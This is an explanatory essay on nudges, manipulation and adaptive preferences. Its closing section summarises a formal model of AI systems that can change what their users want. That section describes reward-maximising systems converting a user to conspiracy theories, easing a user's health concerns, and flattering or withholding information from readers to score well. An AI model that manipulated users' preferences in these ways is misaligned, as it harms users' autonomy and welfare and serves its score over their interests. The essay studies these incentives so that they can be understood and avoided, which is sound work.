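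Defenders of nudges point out that some framing is unavoidable. Something on a shelf has to be at eye level, and a surgeon who gives both the survival rate and the death rate has to say one of them first. They conclude that choosing the frame deliberately isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. A man on his way to a job interview is in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse bumping the rival on purpose.

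The reply defeats the argument as stated, because influence that nobody can avoid doesn't justify influence that somebody chooses. But the man in the subway could have stood still, leaving his rival with only the ordinary jostling, whereas the cafeteria manager has to choose some layout. If he moves the salad away from eye level, something else goes there and sells better. He could draw lots, but he would still be choosing a random layout over one that he expects to be better for his customers. There is no neutral layout, just as there is no neutral baseline for preferences, but some layouts are still better than others, and the manager has to be able to say why he chose his.

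Breakey asks whether an argument could work with people's knowledge and consent, and we can ask the same of a nudge. The manager could put up a sign explaining that the salad is in front because it is healthy. Many customers would probably take it anyway, and the others could object. The doctor in one of Gorin's cases could not explain himself so openly. He has already decided not to give a very old patient an expensive treatment that she is demanding. He tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90% do, so that she will think she refused it herself. This only works if she doesn't know why he chose that number.

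A nudge can change what people choose for lunch without changing what they like. Years of such nudges might change their tastes, and then we would again have to ask whether the new tastes are worth having.

### Manipulation that leaves people better off

Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. Most people would probably forgive him. Still, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it seems it would have been better if he could have helped her honestly. That suggests the manipulation was wrong in some way, even if the good it did outweighed the wrong. Philosophers call such an act pro tanto wrong. If manipulation were wrong only because it harms people, there would have been nothing wrong with what the friend did.

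Gorin reaches a different verdict about a doctor who uses a framing effect to get a severely depressed patient to decide in line with her considered judgement. He thinks this is manipulation but isn't wrong at all, because the patient is not responding well enough to reasons and has good reason, from her own point of view, to decide that way. The two verdicts are compatible if the woman who left her partner can still respond to reasons. The objection to her friend gets weaker the less she is able to do that.

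Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong. The Kantian reason is that it takes away people's agency and insults their dignity, which it could do even when things turn out well. The welfarist reason is that it displaces people's choices about their own lives, which matters for their welfare because they usually know more about their lives than the manipulator does. The welfarist reason therefore allows exceptions when the manipulator knows better.

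Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy explains much about why manipulation is wrong. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that people often manipulate each other in courtship without anyone objecting. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, denies that manipulation is even pro tanto wrong, arguing that no wrong-making feature, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He may be right about the word "manipulation", particularly if it covers the host who jokes with a shy guest. But we can still object to deception in the cases that involve it.

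In the cases of the friend and the doctor, we can say that the manipulation left someone better off because it helped her get what she had already decided on or would have chosen on reflection. We may not be able to say this when manipulation changes a basic preference. Suppose a husband makes his wife feel guilty about staying ashore until she takes up sailing, and after two years she loves it. He did her a favour judging by her present preferences, but she lost two years of weekends judging by her earlier ones. The great advantage of judging by means is that we can say he wronged her by using guilt, without having to choose between her earlier and present preferences. We still have to choose between them to say whether he harmed her.

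### How jazz won them over

Daniel's friend took him to a concert, and Daniel then spent weeks listening on his own. Nobody hid anything from him, tricked him or pressured him. The change in his preference could fail only a test that requires every change of basic preference to come from rational persuasion, since his came from listening and not from an argument. His case is a good reason to reject that test.

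Elsa's cult used psychoactive drugs and coercive persuasion, which are objectionable on most of the accounts. The drugs bypass her reason, and they could presumably have made her love some other kind of music, or no music at all. But trickery is a poor description of what happened to her. The cult's leaders venerate the love of jazz, so if they are sincere, they were trying to make her desires live up to their own ideals, not fall short of them. If we judge by an objective ideal instead, we have to decide whether jazz deserves that much love. And if the cult told her everything in advance, its influence wasn't hidden either. The firmest objection is that the cult used coercion and drugs on her, and this objection would be just as strong if she had come to love something else.

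The accounts disagree most sharply about Finley's case. The videos may all have been honest, and a musician who explains what to listen for in a solo is clearly giving reasons. There was no obvious trickery or pressure. Whether the influence was hidden depends on how easily Finley could have found out why those videos kept appearing. But if the company set up its recommender system to show whatever kept people watching, it didn't care whether the videos gave Finley reasons to love jazz, and by Klenk's definition that makes its influence manipulative. (The discussion of chatbots considers whether the software itself could have intentions.) Jongepier and Klenk report a related worry from Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen, that the designers of commercial websites are typically indifferent to what their users are trying to do, even when both want the same thing. Finley can fairly complain about that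 indifference, but the complaint would be the same if Finley had watched every video and stayed bored, so it doesn't show that anything is wrong with Finley's love of jazz.

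## Judging by how the person's life goes

Whether the woman who took up sailing out of guilt is better off for loving it depends on what makes a life go well. The simplest view is that a person's life goes better the more she gets what she prefers, whatever that is. Many economists and utilitarians like this view because nobody has to say what is good for her. But it fails as a test of influence, because one way to give people more of what they want is to make them want things that are easier to supply.

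### Satisfying people by changing what they want

If Ann wants an apple and has a banana, someone can give her an apple or get her to want the banana. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, points out that a theory that values only the satisfaction of preferences has no reason to favour the apple. She thinks that changing the preference is sometimes right. Suppose a teenager longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons will improve. Her parents would do better to interest her in painting or sport. Or suppose a couple can afford only one honeymoon, and one wants the sea while the other wants the mountains. They can't both get what they want unless one of them changes their mind.

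It is hard to know where this reasoning should stop. Zinke imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her an intense desire for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will badly want it to be even. If everyone were plugged in, they would all have everything they wanted, although nothing outside their heads would have improved. Derek Parfit gave a similar example in 1984, in which someone injects you with an addictive drug and promises you ample supplies. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which you can satisfy at once.

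Zinke argues that most people's desire not to have their desires tampered with doesn't rule out the machine, because the machine can remove that higher-order preference first. She then suggests a rule of satisfying the preferences people already have and changing them only when they can't be satisfied. The rule gives sensible results for the pop star and the machine, but she concedes that preference utilitarianism can't justify it. It seems to rest on the idea that people should form their own preferences, which has no natural place in the theory. The rule would also keep a girl out of school if her family had taught her that women should not read.

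In Parfit's example and Zinke's, the new desires are pointless. The philosopher Richard Arneson offered a more troubling case in 2006. He imagines being married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would immediately remove these desires without side effects. He would then want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and he would satisfy more of his desires over his lifetime than he would without the pill. If satisfying desires is all that matters for his welfare, he should take it, and anyone who slipped it into his coffee would be doing him a favour. Zinke quotes an earlier complaint by John Rawls that people who lived by such a theory would be "ready to consider any new convictions and aims" that promised more satisfaction.

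One argument for the pill is that people often neglect their future tastes and later regret it, as when a young man mistakenly refuses to save for retirement because he can't imagine being old. But the young man will grow old whether or not he saves, while Arneson will want sermons and television only if he takes the pill. If he refuses it, he won't have a future self who is frustrated by that choice.

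The political philosopher Brian Barry replied to Rawls that valuing the satisfaction of desires doesn't commit us to producing as many satisfied desires as possible. We can help people get what they want while being neutral about giving them new wants. On this version of the theory, Arneson's new satisfactions can't make up for losing Sam. It also gives Galbraith the premise he needed, that a firm does a customer no good by creating a want and then satisfying it. But it treats good influences the same way, so the girl's later love of books wouldn't count in the school's favour. This makes her earlier preferences the baseline again, and we still need a reason to use them.

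Another response is that the two lives are too different to compare. Arneson observed that, if so, we should be neither glad nor sad for a friend who swallowed such a pill by accident. That is hard to accept if the friend no longer cares about his wife. A simpler explanation of what he lost is that loving someone and doing philosophy are better for a person than mindless work and television. Anyone who gives this explanation judges his life by something other than how many of his desires he satisfies.

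### Sour grapes and small mercies

A shortage of options can have an effect similar to that of Arneson's imaginary pill. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) introduced the term "adaptive preference" with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides, without tasting them or learning anything about them, that they are sour. Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which a person deliberately tries to want what she can have. He thought character planning was better for autonomy, partly because the person controls it. He also observed that someone who plans her character usually learns to value what she can get, instead of devaluing what she can't, as the fox does.

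Settling for a second choice can easily be mistaken for adaptation. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) describes a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She discovers that she lacks the talent to compose and studies philosophy. If she still thinks composing would have been better, she has taken her second choice, and her preference for philosophy over law is the same as before. She has adapted only if she now prefers philosophy to composing and would turn down a composer's career if someone offered her the talent. Similarly, a fox that can't reach some grapes and leaves to find other food hasn't adapted if it still thinks the grapes are sweet.

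The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have long been poor or oppressed adjust in this way, learning to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible, so their contentment can hide severe deprivation. He cited a health survey from 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. Hardly any of the widows did, although they were among the most deprived people in that society. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), discussed Indian women who had accepted lower pay than men or years of a husband's violence as a woman's lot. If a government measured these women's welfare by how far they got what they asked for, it could raise their score by teaching them to ask for less.

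Nussbaum's alternative is a list of capabilities that everyone should have, such as being able to live in good health, get an education and be safe from assault. A woman without them is badly off even if she never complains.

Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), builds a standard of this kind into the definition. A preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, if it formed in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and if we don't think she would have formed it in better ones. The third condition sets a baseline, but Khader doesn't claim that preferences formed in those better conditions would be free of influence, only that the influences would be better by the standard of Khader's account of flourishing. Khader also found, according to *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020), that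 women who place no value on schooling, and so may seem to think themselves inferior, often compare themselves with their peers in ways that show a clear sense of their own worth.

Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, worries that calling someone's preference adaptive can be disrespectful. She therefore assesses the options a person had rather than the one that person came to prefer. For example, two women might both want to stay at home and raise children, but one turned down a place at university, while the other lives where no university admits women. Terlazzo can say that the second woman's circumstances left her with too little autonomy without criticizing the choice to raise children. We still have to decide which options a person ought to have, since nobody can have all of them, and someone with many options may still lack important ones, such as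 schooling.

### When adaptation weakens consent

If someone's preferences have adapted to bad conditions, it is unclear how much weight her agreement to those conditions should carry. Enoch considers a woman in a very conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She approves of this wholeheartedly, so she would pass a test based on endorsement, and Enoch thinks she would also pass Christman's later test. But it seems wrong to conclude that she is living by her own values when she approves because the oppression was so thorough.

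Enoch proposes that a preference is not fully a person's own if an injustice against her shaped it. Suppose the would-be composer gives a friend her instruments because she now prefers philosophy. Her permission is fully valid if she simply lacked talent, but it may not be if someone lied to her about her talent. Enoch adds that the injustice has to shape the preference in the right way, though he admits that he can't say exactly what that way is. If a kidnapper locks a man in a room that happens to contain a piano, and the man comes to love playing it, the love is still his own. Enoch also thinks that how far a preference is a person's own depends on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played.

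On this view, defective consent removes one objection to interfering but isn't in itself a reason to interfere. Other objections remain, because outsiders may do more harm than good and often can't tell an adapted preference from a sensible choice among bad options. Enoch discusses John Stuart Mill's example of a Mormon woman who agrees to a polygamous marriage. If her community would otherwise leave her single and despised, becoming a man's third wife may be the best choice she has, and a ban would take it away. But her consent doesn't excuse the people who limited her choices, because she agreed only to marry rather than stay single, not to have no better options.

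In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Pettigrew (2024) offers a counterexample. A gay man in a violently homophobic society prefers to solve his problems alone. He can't defeat the oppression that way, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists, and over the years he comes to value working with them for its own sake. He would now rather end the oppression with them than by himself. Injustice shaped this preference, but it seems to be his own. Enoch could reply that people can make such a preference their own, perhaps by endorsing it with a clear understanding of how they got it. The activist understands what his society did to him, but the woman who goes hungry may not understand how her preference was formed, and even if she did, she might still approve of it.

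A second objection is that the account may be circular. Pettigrew imagines a society that offers women caring roles and offers men roles that reward self-interest. Each sex comes to prefer the roles open to it and gets what it prefers, and neither the altruism nor the selfishness is extreme. Whether the society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether it has distorted people's preferences, but on Enoch's account, that depends on whether the society is oppressive. Enoch could avoid the circle by saying that women have a right to the men's jobs, whether or not they want them. That would identify the injustice without mentioning anyone's preferences, but it would rely on a standard of what people are owed that doesn't come from what they want.

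### Whether adaptation explains anything

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), Dale Dorsey argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, something other than the fact that the preferences are adaptive must explain why, such as the badness of what the person prefers or of her circumstances. He takes no position on whether the examples are problematic.

The pop star who takes up painting and the woman who goes hungry have both adapted, but only the woman is badly off, so adaptation isn't enough to make a preference bad for someone. Another woman might have plenty of food and be under no customary pressure to eat less, yet go just as hungry because she has come to like the feeling. Her preference wouldn't be adaptive, but she would be just as malnourished. The malnutrition explains the harm to both women, and adaptation explains at most how the first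 came to accept it.

This argument leaves a gap, because something can contribute to a problem without being necessary or sufficient for it. A dropped match is neither necessary nor sufficient for a forest fire, but it starts some. Dorsey's critics have therefore looked for a fault in adaptation itself. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that the fault lies in how some people revise their reasons. Someone with a long commute might care more about a car's fuel efficiency than about how elegant its interior is. If the economical car becomes unavailable and he decides that interiors matter more, he has made a mistake, because his commute is as long as ever. Enoch makes a related suggestion. If someone pays you to believe that the number of stars is even, the money makes the belief profitable but isn't evidence that it is true. Likewise, the pain of wanting something out of reach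 is a reason to stop wanting it, but doesn't make the thing less desirable.

These accounts seem to identify a kind of irrationality, but they don't show that it does any harm. Enoch accepts that adapting can be a very good idea, even a way to survive. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* goes further and argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. So Dorsey appears to be right about harm, which is the question that matters here. We can't show that a change of preference harmed someone by showing that she adapted.

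Adaptation still affects how well a preference shows what is good for someone. If a diner has tried everything on a long menu and always orders the soup, we have some reason to think the soup suits her. Her liking for it would be weaker evidence if the restaurant served nothing else. The Bengal widows' answers were poor evidence about their health for much the same reason, and a doctor could have checked their health directly.

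This use of adaptation requires a standard other than preference, because it treats the diner's liking as evidence of something. Enoch argues that if preferences are like itches, their history is irrelevant, since an itch is a reason to scratch however you got it. If preferences are more like judgements about what is worth having, their history can show that they are unreliable. But then it is unclear why we should measure welfare by preferences rather than by the things they are judgements about.

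### Power that works by shaping wants

The sociologist Steven Lukes made this problem central to the study of power. In *Power* (1974, expanded in 2005), he described three ways one group can have power over another. It can defeat the other group in an open dispute, keep issues from coming up for decision, or shape what the other group wants so that it has no grievance to raise. Lukes thought the third way was the most insidious. A researcher who counts only open conflicts will miss it, because the people subject to it appear to agree.

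But people who really agree also have no grievance. To tell the two apart, Lukes needs to say that some people want things against their real interests, and his critics ask who decides what those interests are. In a passage Enoch quotes, Lukes admits that talk of "real interests" can seem patronising but says there is "nothing inherently illiberal or paternalist" about it. In the 1974 book, he tried to avoid imposing a standard by identifying people's real interests with what they would choose if free of the power in question. As evidence, he pointed to cases in which lower castes in India took opportunities to escape their position.

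Such evidence is valuable because it shows what people do when their options improve, but it can mislead, since a new option brings its own influences. If villagers leave for the city once a road opens, they may be acting on a wish they had always suppressed or on a new one they picked up from advertisements along the road. We can't find out which by removing every influence on them, for the same reason that we couldn't find a person's original preferences that way.

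Lukes had a stronger case in an American study of air pollution, which compared a city that was slow to act against its steel mills with a neighbour that acted much sooner. He thought it safe to assume that people would rather not be poisoned, provided that they didn't lose their jobs as a result. Almost everyone would accept that. But if clean air does mean losing jobs, someone has to weigh health against work, and the people who live there may be better at that than the sociologist.

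### Testimony that adaptation can't discredit

Outsiders can be too confident in judging how well someone's life is going, as the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes shows in *The Minority Body* (2016). Many disabled people say that they are happy with their lives, and some say they value being disabled and would not want a cure. Outsiders often put this down to adaptation, saying that these people have made the best of a misfortune and can no longer see it as one. Barnes replies that adaptation makes a person's testimony suspect only if we already have reason to think that what she has adapted to is bad, and whether disability is bad is the question in dispute.

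The same reasoning could discredit almost anyone. A gay man in a hostile town may say that he is glad to be gay, and his neighbours may reply that he has just got used to it. Most people would now see that the neighbours were refusing to listen to the person best placed to know. Barnes's comparison shows that saying disabled people have adapted adds nothing to an argument until it has established that disability is bad for people, though the comparison doesn't prove that disability is as harmless as being gay.

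Being content with a life is also different from preferring it. Enoch cites research on people with permanent colostomy bags, who report being happier than they had expected and happier than people with temporary bags. They would still prefer to live without one. Their testimony supports the claim that a life with the bag can go well, but not that the bag makes no difference. A disabled person who says she wouldn't take a cure is making a stronger claim, and we can't dismiss it by pointing to the colostomy patients.

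The same rule about testimony can therefore apply to both Sen's widows and Barnes's disabled people. A doctor could find anaemia or infection in a widow without assuming anything about the value of her life, but no similar examination could show that a deaf woman is wrong to value being deaf.

### The price of an objective standard

By an objective standard of welfare, some things are good or bad for people whatever they think of them. This lets us judge an influence without first working out which of a person's preferences are authentic. If a sect persuades a man to stop eating, it harms him, whether or not his new attitude to food is authentic. But the standard also lets us tell people they are wrong about their own good, which invites paternalism, meaning interference with people for their own benefit and against their wishes.

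Part of this worry is about acting on the judgement. A doctor can think that a patient is ruining his health without being entitled to lock up his cigarettes. Nussbaum asks governments to make sure people are able to live well but leaves the choice to them, so a person with enough food can still fast. This helps less when we are deciding how to influence what people want. A school that teaches children to enjoy vegetables has acted on a view about what they should enjoy, even if it hasn't forced anyone to eat them.

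A standard can also be more or less ambitious. Nearly everyone would accept a short list such as health, safety and being able to read, but such a list doesn't cover most changes of preference. We can't use it to judge whether Beth, whom the brainwashers made as devoted to philosophy as Ann, is better off than she was. With a longer list we might be able to rank a life of philosophy against a more varied one, but far fewer people would accept the ranking.

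Many people would also put autonomy on the list. Enoch thinks a life is better, other things being equal, if the person has a real part in shaping it. If so, we can't fully judge how well Beth's life goes without knowing whether her devotion to philosophy is her own, which again requires us to identify authentic preferences. A fair compromise is to leave autonomy out when asking whether the new preference is bad for her, and to judge separately how she came to have it.

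### Whether jazz was good for them

If welfare is just getting what one wants, Daniel, Elsa and Finley have all gained, because each now has a strong desire that is easy to satisfy. By the same reasoning, the cult could have done Elsa even more good by giving her an intense love of silence. On Barry's version, only Daniel has clearly gained, since he already wanted to hear what his friend heard in the music.

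By an objective standard, loving music makes none of the three worse off. Many lists of what makes a life good include it, and on a shorter list it is at least harmless. Anyone who uses this standard to argue that the cult harmed Elsa therefore has to look beyond her love of jazz to the rest of her life. If the drugs damaged her health or the cult cut her off from her friends, she is worse off, even if she says she has never been happier. Her contentment is weak evidence that her life is going well, because the cult may have left her with little else to be content with. On Enoch's account, her love of jazz also may not be fully her own, because the cult violated her rights in order to produce it, whereas the kidnapped man just happened to have a piano in the room.

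Finley's love of jazz is probably a gain, but the welfare test can find a harm in the habit of watching that the other tests might miss. Suppose Finley watches until three every morning, knows exactly how the recommender system works, and fully endorses the habit. If Finley is exhausted and has stopped seeing friends, we can still say that the habit is bad for Finley, though Finley may reasonably object that this is not our concern.

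## A formal model of an AI system that can change what its user wants

We can judge an influence after it has happened, but someone who trains an AI system has to decide in advance whose preferences it should serve, because training needs a score to maximise. Most training methods assume that the user's preferences stay the same, so they don't address this choice. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption and worked out what happens when a system can change the preferences that determine its score.

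In the opening example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to help her order fast food. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, its best strategy might be to ease her worries about her health until she eats badly without guilt. She would end up satisfied, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made her first request.

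### The parts of the model

Engineers often describe an AI system's choices with a Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. At each step, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns the step a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

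Carroll and colleagues add a user whose reward function can change, and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- *S*, the states the world can be in;
- Θ, the cognitive states the user can be in;
- *A*, the actions open to the system;
- *T*, a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the user, given the present ones and the action;
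- *R*<sub>θ</sub>, a reward function for each cognitive state θ in Θ.

The transition rule allows for influence, since an action can change the user as well as the world. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so every version of the user can rate any step, including those that happen when the user is in a different state. A sober man, for instance, can rate a bartender's choice of what to serve him when he is drunk.

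A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because the methods engineers use to learn what people want can't reliably separate the three. So if a system corrects a user's factual mistake and she then rates her options differently, this counts in the model as a change in her reward function. Carroll and colleagues doubt that it should, but think such changes would be very hard to filter out. Their results therefore cover changes in derived preferences as well as basic ones.

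They call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the user could come to have. The natural reward evolution is the course the user's reward functions would take if the system always did nothing (strictly, a probability distribution over such courses). A policy influences the user if it leads to a different course, and an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best on it influences the user.

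An objective can create an influence incentive without anyone aiming to change the user's preferences. Suppose a designer rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. If random behaviour changes what the user wants, the objective creates an influence incentive by this definition. An earlier definition, by Everitt and colleagues, excludes such side effects because it requires that control over the user's preferences would affect the system's score. The word "incentive" fits the earlier definition better, but the broader one is more useful for finding harm, since a side effect can be as bad as an intended effect.

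### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob uses a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his original state of mind, or leaves him there. He rates the two actions as follows:

| Action | Bob's original rating | Bob's rating as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
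| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he later comes to like them, and the converted Bob wants to see them even if he later loses interest. Over three steps, showing him the theories every time is worth −300 by his original ratings and 300 by his new ones. Doing nothing is worth 30 by the original ratings and −300 by the new ones. No policy is best by both sets of ratings, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

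Now suppose the designer scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and argue that it is roughly what a recommender system maximises if its designers train it to get as many clicks as possible over a long period. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because the original Bob is rating it. But it converts him, so each later one scores 100. Over a horizon of *H* steps:

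- showing conspiracy theories every time scores −100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100*H* − 200;
- doing nothing every time scores 10*H*.

At two steps, influence scores 0 and inaction scores 20. At three steps, influence scores 100 and inaction 30, and the gap grows by 90 with each further step. So a system that maximises real-time reward over three or more steps will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he objects beforehand and nobody told it to change him. (One table in the paper's appendix lists this influence as optimal at every horizon, but these numbers don't support that for real-time reward.)

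A defender of real-time reward can conclude that Bob gains more than he loses only by assuming that the numbers are right and that a point means the same to both versions of Bob. The second assumption is as doubtful here as it was for the salesman who became a contemplative. Both versions also have a reason to exaggerate. If the original Bob knew the ratings would be added together, he could change his from −100 to −1,000 to prevent the conversion. The converted Bob could then raise his own ratings, and neither would have a reason to stop exaggerating.

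In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, influence is harder to defend. A user rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Influence would make her rate both options higher, with inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions of her prefer the system to do nothing. But over two steps, doing nothing scores 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing her and then doing nothing scores 0 + 25 = 25. A system that maximises real-time reward would therefore influence her, against the preference of both versions, because this raises her later ratings.

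### The same numbers in a different story

Diana is lying on the couch, tired, scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. If the trainer nudges her, she exercises, feels energised, and then rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. If it leaves her alone, she goes back to being tired.

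These numbers and transitions are exactly the same as Bob's. But many people who think the system shouldn't convert Bob would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the model's structure may not be enough to determine which behaviour is right. Any rule based only on the numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike, so it will be wrong about one of them if the right answers differ. They add that nudging Diana might be paternalistic, since she may have good reason to want to be left alone.

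We could tell the cases apart by adding more facts to the model, for instance that the conspiracy theories are false and that exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but think it would be very hard to include every relevant fact for a system that works in many situations. We would also still need a standard of value to decide which facts matter.

Another suggestion is to treat Bob's preferences as part of the state of the world and give the system a single reward function that takes them into account. Carroll and colleagues prove that this is always possible once someone has chosen an objective, provided the state also records everything that has happened so far. But the proof takes the objective as given, so it doesn't solve the original problem of how to choose one.

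### Eight choices of whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what each one recommends for Bob if he starts with his original preferences and the horizon is at least three steps.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Result for Bob | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each step | Converts him | Rewards making the user easier to please |
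| Final reward | The user's at the end | Converts him | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in early preferences, or makes the user miserable to satisfy them |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had at each step if the system did nothing | Leaves him alone | Can't aim for better preferences than those, and can still cause bad influence |
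| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each step, but the system may not alter their natural course | Leaves him alone | Rules out good influence along with bad |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, with no later step counted | Leaves him alone | Misses delayed harm and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the set | Needs a justification for the choice |
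| Unanimity | Every set the user could come to have | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing but inaction |

Final reward has some appeal, because people often judge better with hindsight. But it favours converting Bob even when there is only one step. If the system shows him a conspiracy theory, he ends up rating that action at 100, whereas if it does nothing, he rates doing nothing at 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training chatbots in which people compare answers after reading them. A chatbot can then score well by flattering its readers or hiding information from them. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose. For example, it assumes that each reader comes to every new answer in the same frame of mind.

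Initial reward protects Bob only because he started out disliking conspiracy theories. If he had started as a believer, the system would keep him believing and convert him back if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues also imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences he has when he starts. If he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

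A system that serves only a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them, as an example adapted from Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would hate it. The assistant follows the ambitious Derek's ratings, which favour poetry, so it pushes him into it and keeps him there, even though Derek the poet rates every step at −10. Some people think good poems are worth an unhappy life, but few would want an assistant that ignored everything the poet said about it.

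Natural shifts reward lets the user's standards develop as they would have without the system, so it avoids some of this lock-in. It still pushes Derek into poetry, because he would have stayed ambitious without the assistant. Constrained real-time reward prevents this by forbidding the system from changing how his preferences would naturally develop. But the same rule would forbid a maths tutor from giving a pupil a love of maths.

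A designer using privileged reward might pick the preferences of a fully informed self, but would again have to decide which informed self to choose. Another possible objective is Pettigrew's weighted average of past, present and future selves, but someone would have to choose the weights.

Unanimity is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, under the name ParetoUD. It accepts a policy only if:

1. every version of the user that the system could bring about rates the policy at least as highly as inaction;
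2. no other policy that passes the first condition is at least as good by every version's ratings and better by at least one.

This can permit influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the system could encourage either career. Taylor would prefer whichever career he or she ended up in, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. Encouraging either career therefore passes both conditions, while doing nothing fails the second. Bob's original self vetoes the conspiracy theories, so only inaction passes. Tired Diana vetoes the nudge in the same way.

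Kanwal and Tran object that unanimity would probably recommend inaction in many real situations, because inaction always qualifies. Taylor's case shows that inaction can fail the second condition. But the practical worry is fair, and Carroll and colleagues share it. Unanimity also gives a veto to versions of the user who would exist only if the system manipulated her. If a tutor could turn a pupil into someone who hated learning, that version of the pupil could veto the lessons. A real earlier self, such as the girl whose family taught her that women should not read, could also veto good lessons.

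These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice, and they rely on Carroll and colleagues' judgements about which outcomes are bad. The failure of eight objectives also doesn't prove that a ninth would fail. The comparison of Bob and Diana is stronger evidence, because it applies to any objective that uses only the numbers in the model.

### Why a shorter horizon is no general cure

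With real-time reward, the system leaves Bob alone if it plans only one or two steps ahead. Some researchers have therefore recommended short horizons to avoid influence incentives. A short horizon rules out any influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out, and it leaves less time for influence to make up for the reward lost at first. Converting Bob loses 200 points once, because the first conspiracy theory scores −100 instead of 100, and then gains 90 points a step over doing nothing. The gains therefore make up for the loss after about 2.2 steps (200/90).

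Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which one action changes the user's preferences permanently. If the long-run average real-time reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive. A larger initial loss of reward only means that the horizon has to be longer.

Some influence earns a system reward immediately but does harm later. For example, a clickbait headline gets a click today and leaves the reader disillusioned with the site. A system that maximizes only the next click will choose that headline, while one that maximizes clicks over a longer period, or horizon, has a reason to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon can also give the system time to make people addicted.

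Influence may also score higher than inaction only at intermediate horizons. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points on the third and one point less on each step after that. Its total is higher than inaction's only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps, so a designer who tested the system at 5 steps and at 16 would see no problem.

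It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is effectively planning. Suppose a recommender system picks each video by predicting which one will lead to the most viewing over the whole session. Each choice looks short-sighted, but if the company keeps retraining the system on the sessions it produces, then under idealised conditions it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session. Carroll and colleagues suggest treating the longest period covered by such a system's measure of success as its real horizon. They add that changing tastes and prediction errors may weaken this effect in practice.

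### Ignoring the gains from changed preferences

A recommended video can raise a system's score because the viewer enjoys it or because it changes her tastes so that she enjoys later videos more. In 2022, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed path-specific objectives, which reward a system for some of the ways its actions affect the score and not for others. A designer could reward the viewer's enjoyment but not the change in her tastes by scoring each video as if her tastes had followed their natural course. Carroll and colleagues group this with natural shifts reward. Under such an objective, each conspiracy theory scores −100 however many of them Bob has seen, so the system never gains by converting him.

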